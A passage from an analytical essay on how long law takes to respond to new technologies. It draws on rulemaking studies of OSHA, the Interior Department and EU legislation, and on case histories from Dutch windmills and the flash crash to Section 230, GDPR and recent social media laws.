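In a 2013 article, Bennett Moses questioned whether "technology" is a sensible target for regulation. The usual reasons to regulate, such as preventing injury or correcting a market failure, don't depend on whether a device is new. She traces the legal difficulty to new conduct, so she would have lawmakers focus on that conduct instead.

Suppose a state bans photographing neighbours from a drone. Someone with a camera on a long pole can still lawfully take the same picture, and the neighbours lose just as much privacy. Dickinson criticises statutes like this, which regulate one technical method and leave nearly identical conduct alone. If he and Bennett Moses are right, the years between the first drone and the first drone statute measure very little, and it is more useful to ask how long the neighbours' privacy went unprotected.

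But a rule about conduct requires someone to describe the conduct. Nobody can list everything that users will do with a general-purpose AI model, while the developer is easy to identify and controls the design. Naming the technology in the law can be more practical, even when the aim is to prevent injuries, as Congress did when it made train brakes compulsory in 1893.

In a 2018 article, the legal scholar Meg Leta Jones questioned the image of a race between law and technology, which assumes that technology develops independently and law follows. Jones argued that law helps shape technologies. Historical research has also often found that law follows social change, which makes the date of invention a doubtful point from which to measure the lag.

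Lessig gave examples of law and code shaping each other. He suggested that the law could encourage a web browser that tells sites when the user is a child and reveals nothing else about the user. This change to the code would make an old rule work again. In his view, Congress shaped code less carefully in 1998, when it banned tools for breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Companies could then use the locks to prevent copying that copyright law allowed.

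Lessig also described what can happen when lawmakers don't act. In the late 1990s a spammer could buy ten million email addresses for $100 and send mail through other people's servers. Volunteers responded with blacklists of servers that allowed this. One list included the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had its own measures against spam, and Hewlett-Packard began rejecting the university's mail. The university prepared to block Hewlett-Packard's mail in return. These private rules came quickly, but nobody had elected the people who made them, and Lessig thought a law requiring labels on spam would have been simpler.

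Jones's point weakens the claim that law always trails technology, but it also makes delay a bigger problem. If early rules can shape a design, late ones have to change a finished product, and part of Collingridge's dilemma is that change is expensive by then. Lessig saw "little reason to expect an invisible hand of codewriters" to protect the values that law had protected before.

### What waiting is worth

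Waiting can also be the right choice, because it brings information. Suppose a new technology is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and a rule about it would gain society 10 if it is harmful and lose 10 if it is harmless. Passing the rule now is worth 0 on average. If the legislature waits a year, it learns which is true and passes the rule only if the technology is harmful. This is worth 5 on average, minus the average harm h done during that year, so waiting is better than acting now whenever h is below 5.

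If there is also a 10 per cent chance during the year of an irreversible loss of 100 that the rule would have prevented, the value of waiting falls by 10, to −5 − h. Acting now is still worth 0, so it is better even if the ordinary harm, h, is zero. The table shows this case and two milder changes to the example.

| Change to the example | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if |
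|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5 − h | h is below 5 |
| The year's evidence is right only three times in four | 0 | 2.5 − h | h is below 2.5 |
| The legislature can repeal a mistaken rule, which cuts its loss from 10 to 4 | 3 | 5 − h | h is below 2 |
| There is a 10 per cent chance of an irreversible loss of 100 | 0 | −5 − h | never |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what each side has to believe. If h is 1, a 4 per cent chance of an irreversible loss of 100 is enough to cancel the advantage of waiting. The result also depends on how well the rule works. With h at 1 and the original 10 per cent risk, acting now is better only if the rule removes more than 40 per cent of the danger, which a hurried rule about a poorly understood technology might not do.

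Waiting is also less useful if it produces no new evidence. Companies often hold the evidence about frontier AI, as California found, so a government that only waits a year may learn little. It could instead require reports immediately and leave more burdensome decisions for later. A rule that is easy to repeal also lets a government act now and change course later. Easterbrook similarly wanted property rights to be easy to reassign because the first allocation would often be wrong.

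The same reasoning can support holding back the technology instead of the law. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the value of waiting in 1974 by considering building projects that would permanently destroy a natural environment, and their argument favoured caution about such projects. If releasing an AI model is harder to undo than passing a statute, the case for waiting is stronger for the release.

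### Permissionless innovation

The policy writer Adam Thierer argued in his 2014 book *Permissionless Innovation* that the public should usually bear the risk of new technology while the evidence comes in, and that people should be free to try new things unless somebody shows that those things do harm. Dickinson adopts this as his default and describes it as a way of allocating burdens. Under it, courts still compensate people for actual injuries, but inventors do not have to prove in advance that their products are safe.

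Thierer's case rests partly on harms that nobody sees. Dickinson illustrates these with the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve new medicines in the United States. The public blames the agency's officials if they approve a drug that later kills people, but few patients who die while a drug is held back learn that it would have saved them. Officials therefore have reason to be too cautious, which lengthens regulatory delay. Approval also favours large companies, which can afford the paperwork and may help to write the requirements.

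These are good reasons not to require licences for most software. A photo-editing program that fails does limited damage, and its maker can usually fix it within days. The argument is much weaker for harm that nobody can repair, as the 10 per cent example showed. Thierer can answer that frightened people find irreversible dangers everywhere, and that a lost invention may be irreversible too. Both points are true, but neither makes a real danger smaller. The disagreement therefore depends on evidence about the particular technology.

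Permissionless innovation also relies on the threat of damages to keep companies careful, which fails when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a company with $50 million in assets has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 billion accident, and a $1 million precaution would remove the risk. The precaution is worthwhile for society because it prevents an expected harm of $10 million. But the company can lose no more than its $50 million, so its expected loss is only $500,000, and it saves money by skipping the precaution.

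Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay the damages it would owe. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers can estimate the risk and will cover the full amount, but it is itself a requirement that companies must meet before they act. Even a rich company is judgment-proof for the largest harms. In its suit against OpenAI, Idaho mentions "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", and whatever the probability of such a collapse, no court could award damages after it.

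### What slow procedure pays for

Some delay comes from steps that people value for their own sake. Publishing a draft rule gives the people it will affect a chance to point out mistakes, and votes in a legislature let citizens see whom to blame. Lessig worried about governments that avoid this blame. He described a Reagan-era rule that stopped doctors in federally funded family planning clinics from discussing abortion. Many patients would have taken the silence for their doctor's own opinion rather than the government's policy. He thought officials could hide their choices even better in software, because users tend to assume that a program's limits are just how it works.

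But consultation accounts for only part of the delay. The American comment period is short compared with lags of several years, and the EU's closed trilogues give the public little chance to comment, even if they help ministers and an elected parliament to agree. Slowness also looks less fair given McGarity's account of companies paying to delay rules.

The other benefit is stability. People can plan a business, a loan or a career around rules they expect to last, and a law that changed with every new AI model would be expensive to follow. Dickinson would combine stability with flexibility by using broad standards, such as a duty to act reasonably, and letting courts work out the details as the facts change. Montana tried this in 1995, when it replaced its daytime speed limit for cars with a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. The standard could have suited any future car without amendment,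 but the state's supreme court struck it down in 1998 because drivers could not tell what speed was legal.

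## Studies of timing across many rules and technologies

The Air Commerce Act shows how much a lag depends on the dates chosen, but one statute cannot show whether its lag was unusual. Some researchers have therefore timed the formal steps of lawmaking across dozens or thousands of rules. Others have compared several technologies over long periods to see when in each technology's life the law responded.

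### Fifty-eight workplace standards

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, timed rulemaking at the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), McGarity's main example of ossification. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers the 58 significant standards that OSHA issued from 1981 to 2010. They took an average of seven years and nine months. The slowest, on scaffolds at building sites, took just over 19 years, from 1977 to 1996. The fastest, which changed the exposure limits for hundreds of air contaminants at once, took 15 months, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk at existing levels.

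GAO measured the time from when OSHA announced that it was working on a standard, usually through a notice in the Federal Register, to when it published the final rule. This took an average of 93 months, 54 of them before OSHA published its draft and 39 after. A study that started counting at the draft would have missed more than half of that time.

The officials and outside experts whom GAO interviewed gave three main reasons for the delays:

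- **Procedure.** Most of the extra requirements date from 1980 or later. OSHA officials estimated that consulting a panel of small businesses adds about eight months, and that designing an industry survey and getting White House approval for it takes at least a year.
- **Changing priorities.** The political appointees who run OSHA typically stay for about three years, and new ones tend to change its plans.
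- **Court review.** Judges must find "substantial evidence" for an OSHA standard, a stricter test than most agencies face. OSHA also has to show that each industry affected can afford the standard and has the technology to meet it. Its staff gather much of the evidence by visiting workplaces, and usually need the employer's permission.

These are well-informed opinions, but GAO also found some statistical evidence that priorities matter. The nine standards for which Congress or a court had set a timetable took 55 months on average, while the other 49 must have averaged about 100 months. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of a deadline, because Congress also excused at least three of the nine from some of the usual procedure.

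OSHA could also move faster by assigning more people. A new standard typically had a team of five. For its rule on ergonomics, meant to prevent injuries from repetitive or awkward work, the agency assigned nearly 50 full-time staff from its standards office and half of its economists. The rule went from draft to final version in a year, while work on several other standards stalled. Congress then cancelled the ergonomics rule.

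Few of the 58 standards dealt with anything new. They covered ladders, ditches, logging, grain silos and asbestos, so the period GAO measured often began decades after people knew about the danger. The study measures how long an agency takes once it has decided to act, which is only the last part of regulatory lag.

Workers still had some legal protection in the meantime. OSHA's statute imposes a general duty on employers to keep workplaces free of recognised deadly hazards. OSHA used it against Walmart after a crowd of about 2,000 shoppers trampled a worker to death in 2008. But the agency has to prove that the industry already recognises the hazard, and officials told GAO that this makes the duty hard to use when a hazard is just emerging.

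### The same standards, sorted two ways

Standards that OSHA finished in the 1980s took an average of 70 months, compared with 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s, and GAO concluded that there was "no clear trend". GAO's report also gives each standard's start date, so all 58 standards can be sorted by the decade in which work began.

| Decade | Average for standards finished in the decade | Average for standards begun in the decade |
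|---|---|---|
| 1970s | not covered | 154 months (11 standards) |
| 1980s | 70 months (24 standards) | 79 months (35 standards) |
| 1990s | 118 months (23 standards) | 87 months (8 standards) |
| 2000s | 91 months (10 standards) | 57 months (4 standards) |

Sorting the standards by start date makes OSHA appear to have become almost three times as fast, but only because the data leave out standards finished before 1981 or still unfinished in 2010. The 1970s group therefore contains only slow standards, and the 2000s group only quick ones. When GAO reported, OSHA had been working on silica since 1997, on beryllium since 2000 and on walking surfaces since 2003. It issued all three rules between March 2016 and January 2017. Adding them raises the averages for the 1990s and the 2000s to roughly 100 months each.

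Sorting by finish date can also mislead, because it would make the 1980s look fast even if OSHA's pace had not changed. OSHA opened in 1971, so a standard it finished in 1983 could have taken at most 12 years, while one it finished in 1996 could have taken 25.

The drop in the number of standards is clearer than the drop in their speed. OSHA finished 24 standards in the 1980s, 23 in the 1990s and 10 in the 2000s. GAO's list includes a 2006 health standard for hexavalent chromium, a cause of lung cancer, which took 12 years and seven months, so McGarity overstates the decline when he claims that OSHA's output stopped in 2001.

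### Tests of whether procedure slows rules

OSHA is an extreme case, and GAO had no data from before most of the procedure was added. Yackee and Yackee collected all 2,792 rules that the US Department of the Interior proposed for public comment between 1950 and 1990, and matched them to final rules. The department manages public land, national parks, wildlife and relations with Native American tribes. Scholars date ossification to the mid-1970s, so Yackee and Yackee compared proposals made up to 1975 with later ones.

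| | Proposals from 1950 to 1975 | Proposals from 1976 to 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Final within 200 days | about 80% | about 40% |
| Final within one year | about 90% | about 65% |
| Time until 90% were final | about one year | about two years |
| Proposals that ever became final | nearly 89% | nearly 88% |

The first three rows, which leave out proposals the department abandoned, show a clear slowdown. But in the later period the department abandoned no more of its proposals than before, and it issued over 50 per cent more rules a year. It also showed no sign of switching to informal orders and press releases to avoid the procedure.

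Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for serious ossification was weak. They used a benchmark from McGarity, who had written that early Federal Trade Commission rules took one to two years and that an ossified rule might take five. Only 17 of Interior's rules, less than 1 per cent, took five years or more. They also suggested that the public benefited from the extra time. A typical final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because the agency had begun to answer comments. In 1959 it could respond to all of them by stating that it had considered "all relevant matters presented".

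The study found that the time doubled, and it probably understates the increase. Yackee and Yackee started counting when an agency published a draft, but an agency that expects a lawsuit will do more of its research before then, a weakness they acknowledge. They also could not count the rules that officials never proposed because they expected opposition.

The choice of department also matters, because McGarity's claim was about high-stakes rules and many of Interior's were routine. Interior's most contentious rules did take longer. From 1974 to 1990, the department's wildlife agency finished almost all of its ordinary rules within a year of proposing them, but fewer than 60 per cent of its rules under the Endangered Species Act, which can stop people from building or logging on their own land.

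In the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, the law professor Richard Pierce replied that the two periods could not test the thesis. He argued that the people who know each agency's work are the best judges of how long is too long, and that "a veritable army" of them consider ossification a serious problem. Their knowledge is useful, but people tend to remember the rules that went badly, so counting is needed too.

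Other counts cover more agencies but begin after much of the procedure was already in place. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, used data on all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. They found that procedural constraints might speed rules up, although the effect faded or reversed as a proposal aged. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) reports that Kerwin and Furlong's 1992 analysis of 150 EPA rules found almost no link between White House review and how long a rule took. It also reports that nine of the ten agencies in a study by Anne Joseph O'Connell averaged less than two years. O'Connell (2007) built her dataset from twenty years of the agendas that agencies publish twice a year.

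The averages rise when researchers measure from an earlier point and include only the important rules. In 2016 the campaign group Public Citizen measured from a rule's first appearance in the agenda and included only "economically significant" rules, broadly those with an effect of $100 million or more a year. According to Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), the average was about two and a half years, and almost four at the EPA. Rules with a published advance notice averaged over four years.

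Some of the delay may be deliberate. In *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay*, the political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter finds that a rule's complexity does not explain how long agencies hold it back. She argues that officials time rules to protect them from political opponents. If so, an agency may take a long time because it is waiting for a better moment, and removing procedural steps would do little to shorten such a delay.

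### From a statute to a draft rule

A more recent dataset deals with two of these problems, because it starts with the statute and includes cases where no draft rule followed. Haeder and Yackee describe it in *How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?* (The Regulatory Review, 2020). They took almost 350 laws that gave the Interior Department new power to make rules and looked for the first draft rule under each one. Although the dataset is recent, the laws in it date from 1950 to 1987.

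The wording of the law made a large difference. In 69 of the laws, Congress wrote that the department "shall" or "must" make a rule. About half of these led to a draft within a year, and about 60 per cent within four years. The other 279 mostly used words like "may". Fewer than a fifth of these led to a draft within a year, and about a quarter within four years.

When a law says an agency "may" make a rule, the agency is free not to, so an unused power is not necessarily a failure. It is more troubling that about 40 per cent of the rules agencies "must" make had no draft four years later. Statutory deadlines do not guarantee compliance either. *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines* reports that federal agencies missed more than 1,400 of them between 1995 and 2014.

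These results also help interpret a lag measured up to the passage of a statute. After Congress passes a law that permits regulation of a technology, the most likely outcome, at least on Interior's record, is that no draft rule appears within four years.

### How long EU laws take

Under the European Union's ordinary legislative procedure, laws that Parliament and the Council agreed at first reading took 17 months on average in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term and 18 months in the term before, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Laws that went to a second reading averaged 39 months in both terms, and none went to a third.

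The low first-reading average includes many minor amendments and emergency measures. Major laws adopted at first reading can take much longer. The EU AI Act, for example, took more than three years. *How Long Is the EU Legislative Process?* (2025), by the law firm Clifford Chance, lists the 46 financial services laws adopted under the 2019–2024 Commission. These took between two and 51 months from proposal to publication, with an average of 25 months, compared with 24 under the previous Commission.

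Five of the 46 laws were responses to the Covid-19 pandemic and took between two and nine months. Without them the average would be about 27 months. The same institutions, under the same treaties, could therefore pass a law in a few months when they agreed it was urgent. The emergency laws mostly made narrow changes to existing laws, so they are a poor guide to how fast the EU could write a new one from scratch.

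As in the American studies, an average of completed laws leaves out proposals that stalled. Clifford Chance counts 22 financial proposals that were still unresolved when the Commission's term ended. One of them, a plan for a common European deposit insurance scheme, dated from 2015.

Clifford Chance also shows that the legislative procedure can be a small part of the total delay. The EU's regulation on crypto-assets took 33 months from proposal in September 2020 to publication in June 2023. But the Commission had been preparing it for more than 30 months before the proposal, and the rules did not fully apply until the end of December 2024. Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, had launched in January 2009. Of the 16 years from then until the regulation fully applied, more than nine passed before the Commission began work on it, and the legislative procedure took less than three.

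### Coins, windmills and registers

To explain those earlier years, researchers have to follow the technology as well as the law. In *The Conduit between Technological Change and Regulation*, Kolacz and Quintavalla (2018) follow both for money, windmills and data storage. They conclude that lawmakers respond when a technology is in wide use and causing problems that existing law cannot handle, and that an invention alone does not prompt a response.

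Their best case is the Dutch windmill. From the fifteenth century, farmers used windmills to pump water off low-lying fields into a storage basin, which drained into a river. Each mill helped its owner, but together they could overfill the basin and flood the surrounding land. People on higher and lower ground fought over how much water the basin should hold. The regional water authorities enlarged the sluices and began requiring permits for mills, and in 1562 the authority for Delfland, the area around Delft, fixed the water level by decree.

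No single mill would have justified these rules, because the harm came from the number of mills. Counting the lag from the invention would be absurd here, since people in Persia had used wind power long before. But an earlier decree complicates the conclusion drawn from this case. In 1444, Delfland had already told the owners of drainage mills to run them whenever there was enough wind, which Kolacz and Quintavalla mention made the flooding worse. The law therefore addressed windmills before the 118 years had passed, first with a rule that promoted their use and later with one that dealt with the harm.

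Modern wind turbines followed a similar course in less time, with the state again promoting the technology before restricting it. The Dutch government launched a large programme to develop them in the 1970s, residents objected to the noise, and the authorities adopted environmental rules a few years later.

The evidence on money is mostly a list of rules. In 1580 the Polish king Stefan Batory set the type and weight of coins and how mints should make them. In 2018 a Polish law on money laundering defined virtual currencies, nine years after cryptocurrencies appeared. For data storage, Kolacz and Quintavalla describe tax registers from ancient Rome onwards and date special legislation about registers to the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. States create tax registers for their own use, so it is hard to say what the law lagged behind. Neither case includes a date when use became "widespread",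 so nobody can calculate a lag or check that the law came after widespread use.

The selection of cases is a bigger problem. Kolacz and Quintavalla chose technologies that had prompted regulation and excluded laws passed early out of fear of a new technology, so they were bound to find that laws come late. They mention one exception themselves, the attempts to regulate self-driving cars before many people used them. The Soviet aviation decree of 1921 is another. Their conclusion may well describe most technologies, but three cases picked this way cannot establish how often it holds.

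### Hacking, fast trading and self-driving cars

Three more recent technologies have better dates. The table shows how long the law took with each, counted from different events.

| Technology | Start event | End event | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hacking | "Blue boxes" on sale, 1971 | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, 1986 | 15 years |
| Computer hacking | "Blue boxes" on sale, 1971 | Operation Sundevil, 1990 | 19 years |
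| High-frequency trading | First possible, 1998 | US trading halts, June 2010 | 12 years |
| High-frequency trading | Rapid growth, 2005 | US trading halts, June 2010 | 5 years |
| High-frequency trading | Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | US trading halts, 10 June 2010 | 5 weeks |
| Self-driving cars | Desert race, October 2005 | Nevada statute, June 2011 | 5 years 8 months |

Blue boxes let people make free calls by imitating the tones that controlled the American telephone network. Counting from 1971 treats their use as the beginning of hacking, though few people then had a computer that an outsider could reach. Counting from around 1980, when home computers were spreading, would shorten the lag before the 1986 act to about six years. Prosecutors had also been charging blue-box users with wire fraud, under a statute much older than the device. The end of the lag is just as uncertain, because serious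 enforcement came only in 1990 with Operation Sundevil, a series of Secret Service raids.

High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in the "flash crash". The exchanges already had a rule that stopped all trading if the Dow Jones index fell by 10 per cent, but the index fell by at most 9.16 per cent. On 10 June the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a new rule that required exchanges to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes.

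This is one of the fastest recorded responses to a failure in a new technology, and several things made it easy. The harm had an exact date, and everyone in the industry had seen it. The SEC already had the power to approve exchange rules and could speed up its approval. The exchanges knew how to halt trading, because they had done it for the whole market since the late 1980s. The first version was also a trial that ran only until December and covered only the shares in one major index.

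The new rule stopped trading after a sudden price change, whatever the cause, but placed no limits on high-frequency traders themselves. Germany passed a law in 2013 that required these traders to have a licence. EU-wide rules took effect in January 2018, seven years and eight months after the crash. A committee of the European Parliament had voted to make traders leave every order open for at least half a second, but the final law did not include this requirement. The lag after the flash crash was therefore five weeks if measured to the rule that halts trading, or nearly eight years if measured to the EU-wide rules on high-frequency traders.

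Lawmakers addressed the self-driving cars in the table before customers could use them. In October 2005 several driverless vehicles completed a desert race organised by the Pentagon's research agency. Google began testing cars on public roads a few years later, and had driven more than 100,000 miles by the time it announced the project in 2010. Most states had no law allowing or banning such cars. In January 2011 a Google lobbyist asked Nevada's legislators for a law that would let the state test and certify them, and the state passed one by June.

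Google wanted this law, so the delay before it was more like a wait for permission than a lag in protecting the public. The lag would be negative if measured from the first sale to the public, because the law came first. The statute left the details to Nevada's motor vehicle department and did not settle who would pay if a car caused an accident, so a lag measured to a rule on liability had not ended when the statute passed.

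All three technologies were already controversial or famous when someone timed them. A technology that caused no trouble, or whose trouble nobody noticed, would not be on such a list, so averaging the lags in the table would not give a typical lag. The lags range from five weeks to 19 years mostly because of which events were chosen as the start and end.

### Whether lags have grown

The historical cases seem to show lags shrinking over time, though the comparison is imperfect. Printing with movable type reached Europe around 1439, and Britain's first copyright statute, the Statute of Anne, came some 270 years later, in 1710. Poland defined cryptocurrencies in law nine years after they appeared. But Venice had a crude form of copyright during the Renaissance, which would make the first lag much shorter, and books spread slowly at first. The comparison also leaves out recent technologies that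 no law yet covers.

The studies of procedure are better evidence on whether institutions have slowed down, because they time the same steps in the same body. The only clear increase in time taken was at the Interior Department in the mid-1970s. After about 1980 the figures are roughly flat. EU laws agreed at first reading took a month less in the latest term than in the one before, and financial laws took a month more. An agency afraid of lawsuits would do its extra work in the stage before the draft. At OSHA, that stage averaged 40 months for standards finished in the 1980s, 68 in the 1990s and 55 in the 2000s.

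This fits poorly with Marchant's claim that legal institutions are getting slower, at least since the 1980s. The lag could still be growing, because legislators could be starting later even if they finish just as fast. None of these procedural datasets records when people first recognised the harm, so they can't show whether this is happening.

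## How long law took to respond to the internet and social media

Those datasets don't record when somebody first recognised the problem, but the history of a single statute can often supply that date. Congress acted within months of it for the early internet, while most governments took years to act on social media.

### Two early American statutes

In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud on a message board. The brokerage sued Prodigy for libel, and on 24 May 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy was the publisher of the post. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Liability for Content Hosts*, the court relied on Prodigy's "editorial control", which it exercised through software that screened posts and "Board Leaders" who removed messages that broke its rules. In 1991 another court had cleared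 CompuServe, a competitor that did not screen posts. An online service was therefore legally safer if it did not try to remove abuse.

Representatives Chris Cox and Ron Wyden wrote an amendment to reverse the ruling. The House approved it 420 to 4 in August 1995, and President Clinton signed it on 8 February 1996 as Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Section 230 does not treat a platform as the publisher of what its users post, and it lets the platform remove posts in good faith without becoming liable. Cox (2020) describes the principle as making people liable for the illegal content they create, while generally protecting platforms that had no part in developing it.

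The lag was eight and a half months if counted from the Prodigy ruling, and two years and nine months if counted from April 1993, when the physics laboratory CERN released the web's software for anyone to use. It was more than 16 years if counted from 1979, when CompuServe began selling online services to home users.

Congress was also quick to protect children's privacy. Campaigners complained in 1996 that websites were questioning children about themselves, and in June 1998 the FTC reported that 89 per cent of the children's sites it surveyed collected personal information. Clinton signed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act on 21 October 1998, less than five months after the report and five and a half years after CERN's release of the web. The act requires sites to get a parent's consent before they collect data from a child under 13. It took effect 18 months later, once the FTC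 had written the rules, and the agency announced the first fines under the act in April 2001.

Both statutes were short additions to much larger bills, one on telecommunications and the other on the federal budget. Online companies wanted the first, and few people would defend the practices the second restricted.

A more controversial part of the 1996 act was the Communications Decency Act, which Senator James Exon had introduced in February 1995 to keep indecent material away from minors, according to EFF, a digital rights group. In June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down its main bans because they would also have suppressed speech that adults had a right to. Congress had acted promptly on both matters, but only the part that protected companies survived.

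### Early rules that became hard to change

Judges soon broadened Section 230. An anonymous user put Kenneth Zeran's phone number on fake AOL advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, and he received many angry calls. He complained to AOL, but more advertisements appeared. In November 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected AOL even after he had told it about the posts.

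Congress first made a substantial cut to Section 230's immunity in April 2018, 22 years after the original act. In 2016, a federal appeals court had ruled that Section 230 protected Backpage, a classified advertising site, from a lawsuit by girls whom traffickers had sold through the site. Congress responded within about two years by allowing more lawsuits over sex trafficking.

Broader reform was harder because critics wanted opposite things. *Section 230 Retrospective* (Cox, 2022) gives six examples of bills to change the law. Three have "censorship" in their titles and were meant to discourage platforms from removing lawful posts. Another, the EARN IT Act, would have exposed platforms to more lawsuits over images of child abuse, encouraging them to remove more. Repeal might also achieve less than its supporters hope. According to *Section 230* (Brannon and Holmes, 2024), the First Amendment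 might still block some claims against platforms for hosting or removing other people's speech, though it probably protects them less than the statute does.

This fits Collingridge's account of late control. Hardly any businesses depended on Section 230's immunity in 1996, but by 2018 social networks, video sites and review sites had all developed under it. The rule's survival does not prove that it was a mistake, since many people still support it on its merits, including operators of small websites who could not afford to defend a lawsuit over every comment.

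In the children's privacy law, the details Congress left to the FTC have been easier to update than those written into the statute. In 2013 the FTC extended its rules to tracking cookies and location data. The age limit is in the statute, so only Congress can raise it. The sponsors' first draft would also have required sites to notify the parents of teenagers up to 16, but Congress dropped this, and 13 became the usual minimum age for a social media account.

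The European Union's e-commerce directive of 2000 also gave companies that host users' posts immunity from liability for illegal posts until they know about them. The directive also lets an online company operate across the EU mainly under the law of its home country, which for Facebook and Google is Ireland. European lawmakers later added duties but kept the immunity, as the European Commission confirms in its answers to questions about the Digital Services Act. Adding duties was easier than in the United States because a duty to handle complaints is compatible with an immunity that ends when a complaint arrives.

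### European privacy law

The European Commission proposed Europe's first general data protection law in 1990, before the public could use the web. The EU adopted it as a directive in October 1995, two and a half years after CERN released the web's software to the public. Its drafters mostly had company and government databases in mind, but they wrote it to cover automatic processing of personal data in general. Lawyers call such a law technology-neutral because it regulates conduct or effects rather than a named technology. The EU's Court of Justice applied the directive in 2003 to a Swedish parish volunteer who had described her colleagues on a web page, and in 2014 to Google, which did not exist in 1995.

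Europe already had a privacy law, but its national versions were uneven and its penalties were small. Member states had to pass their own laws by October 1998, but France did not finish until August 2004. After the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users, the British regulator fined Facebook £500,000 in October 2018. This was the most the old law allowed, and equal to about eight minutes of Facebook's 2017 revenue.

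The replacement, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Commission opened a consultation in July 2009 and proposed the regulation on 25 January 2012. The EU adopted it on 27 April 2016, and it applied from 25 May 2018, six years and four months after the proposal and eight years and ten months after the consultation opened.

The EU took 51 months to adopt the General Data Protection Regulation, a year longer than the average for EU laws that go to a second reading. Members of the European Parliament proposed nearly 4,000 amendments, some of them copied from lobbyists' papers, but Parliament still settled its position in March 2014. The national ministers in the Council took until June 2015 to agree on theirs. The two institutions then took only six months to reach a deal.

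The ministers in the Council were slower still with the ePrivacy Regulation, which would have replaced a 2002 directive on tracking and confidential communications. The Commission proposed it in January 2017 and hoped it would apply alongside the GDPR in May 2018. Parliament was ready to negotiate within ten months, but the Council took four years. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, and the Council of the European Union's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025) dates the formal decision to 16 July, eight and a half years after the proposal.

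Lewis Silkin's *Long awaited ePrivacy Regulation is finally dead* (2025) quotes the Commission's two reasons for the withdrawal: there was "no foreseeable agreement", and newer technology and legislation had made the text outdated. The procedure was so slow that the draft became obsolete before anyone could adopt it. EDRi's *The ePrivacy Regulation proposal has been withdrawn* (2025) blames industry lobbying and governments concerned about national security. EDRi is a party to the dispute, having campaigned for stricter rules, but the four years the Council took do suggest that the main obstacle lay with the governments.

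### Four laws for social media

Mark Zuckerberg launched Facebook for Harvard students on 4 February 2004 and opened it to the general public in September 2006. On 4 October 2012 he announced that a billion people used it every month. The table shows, to the nearest month, the time from the launch, from this announcement and from the first official plan for each of four later laws to that law's adoption. The first official plan was a draft law in Germany, a Commission proposal in the EU, a white paper (a formal policy document) in Britain and a prime minister's announcement in Australia.

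| Law and date of adoption | From Facebook's launch | From a billion users | From the first official plan | From adoption until the first main duties applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Network Enforcement Act, 30 June 2017 | 13 years 5 months | 4 years 9 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| EU Digital Services Act, 19 October 2022 | 18 years 8 months | 10 years | 1 year 10 months | 10 months |
| UK Online Safety Act, 26 October 2023 | 19 years 9 months | 11 years 1 month | 4 years 7 months | 1 year 5 months |
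| Australian minimum-age law, 10 December 2024 | 20 years 10 months | 12 years 2 months | 3 months | 1 year |

The German act requires large social networks to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other illegal posts within a week. The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers a wider range of online services and requires the largest to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Online Safety Act imposes similar duties in Britain, with special protections for children. Australia requires ten named platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts.

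Each of these governments published its plan only after most of the time between Facebook's launch and the law's adoption had passed. The formal steps from plan to adoption took about a tenth of that time in the EU, less than a quarter in Britain, and about 2 per cent or less in Germany and Australia.

### Why governments waited

Some of the delay in those earlier years came from trying soft law first, not from slow recognition of the problem. In Germany, Justice Minister Heiko Maas wrote to Facebook in August 2015 about racist posts as large numbers of refugees arrived, and the major platforms promised that December to review complaints within a day. A government-funded test in early 2017 found that Facebook removed only 39 per cent of the illegal posts that ordinary users reported, and Twitter 1 per cent. Maas published a draft law on the day he presented these results, and parliament passed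 it three and a half months later, shortly before a federal election. The lag from his letter to the law's passage was 22 months, and the government spent most of that time waiting to see whether soft law would work.

The German act was also relatively easy to write because it enforced about twenty existing criminal laws, such as the ban on incitement to hatred, and created no new ones. Critics still feared that platforms would delete lawful posts to avoid fines of up to €50 million.

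The Commission tried soft law for longer. It agreed a code of conduct on hate speech with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube in May 2016, then waited four and a half years before proposing the DSA. The home-country rule in the 2000 directive prevented Germany from solving the problem alone. In 2022 a court in Cologne ruled that some later additions to the German act could not bind Google and Meta (Facebook's owner), which have their European headquarters in Ireland. An EU-wide law avoided this conflict but needed agreement among 27 governments.

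Britain had the slowest procedure. According to the official notes to the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023), the government published its white paper in April 2019 and received more than 2,400 responses by July. It finished answering them in December 2020 and published a draft bill in May 2021. A committee of both houses studied the draft until December. The bill entered Parliament in March 2022, almost three years after the white paper. It then took 19 months to pass, which the law firm HFW attributes partly to changes of leadership in the governing party.

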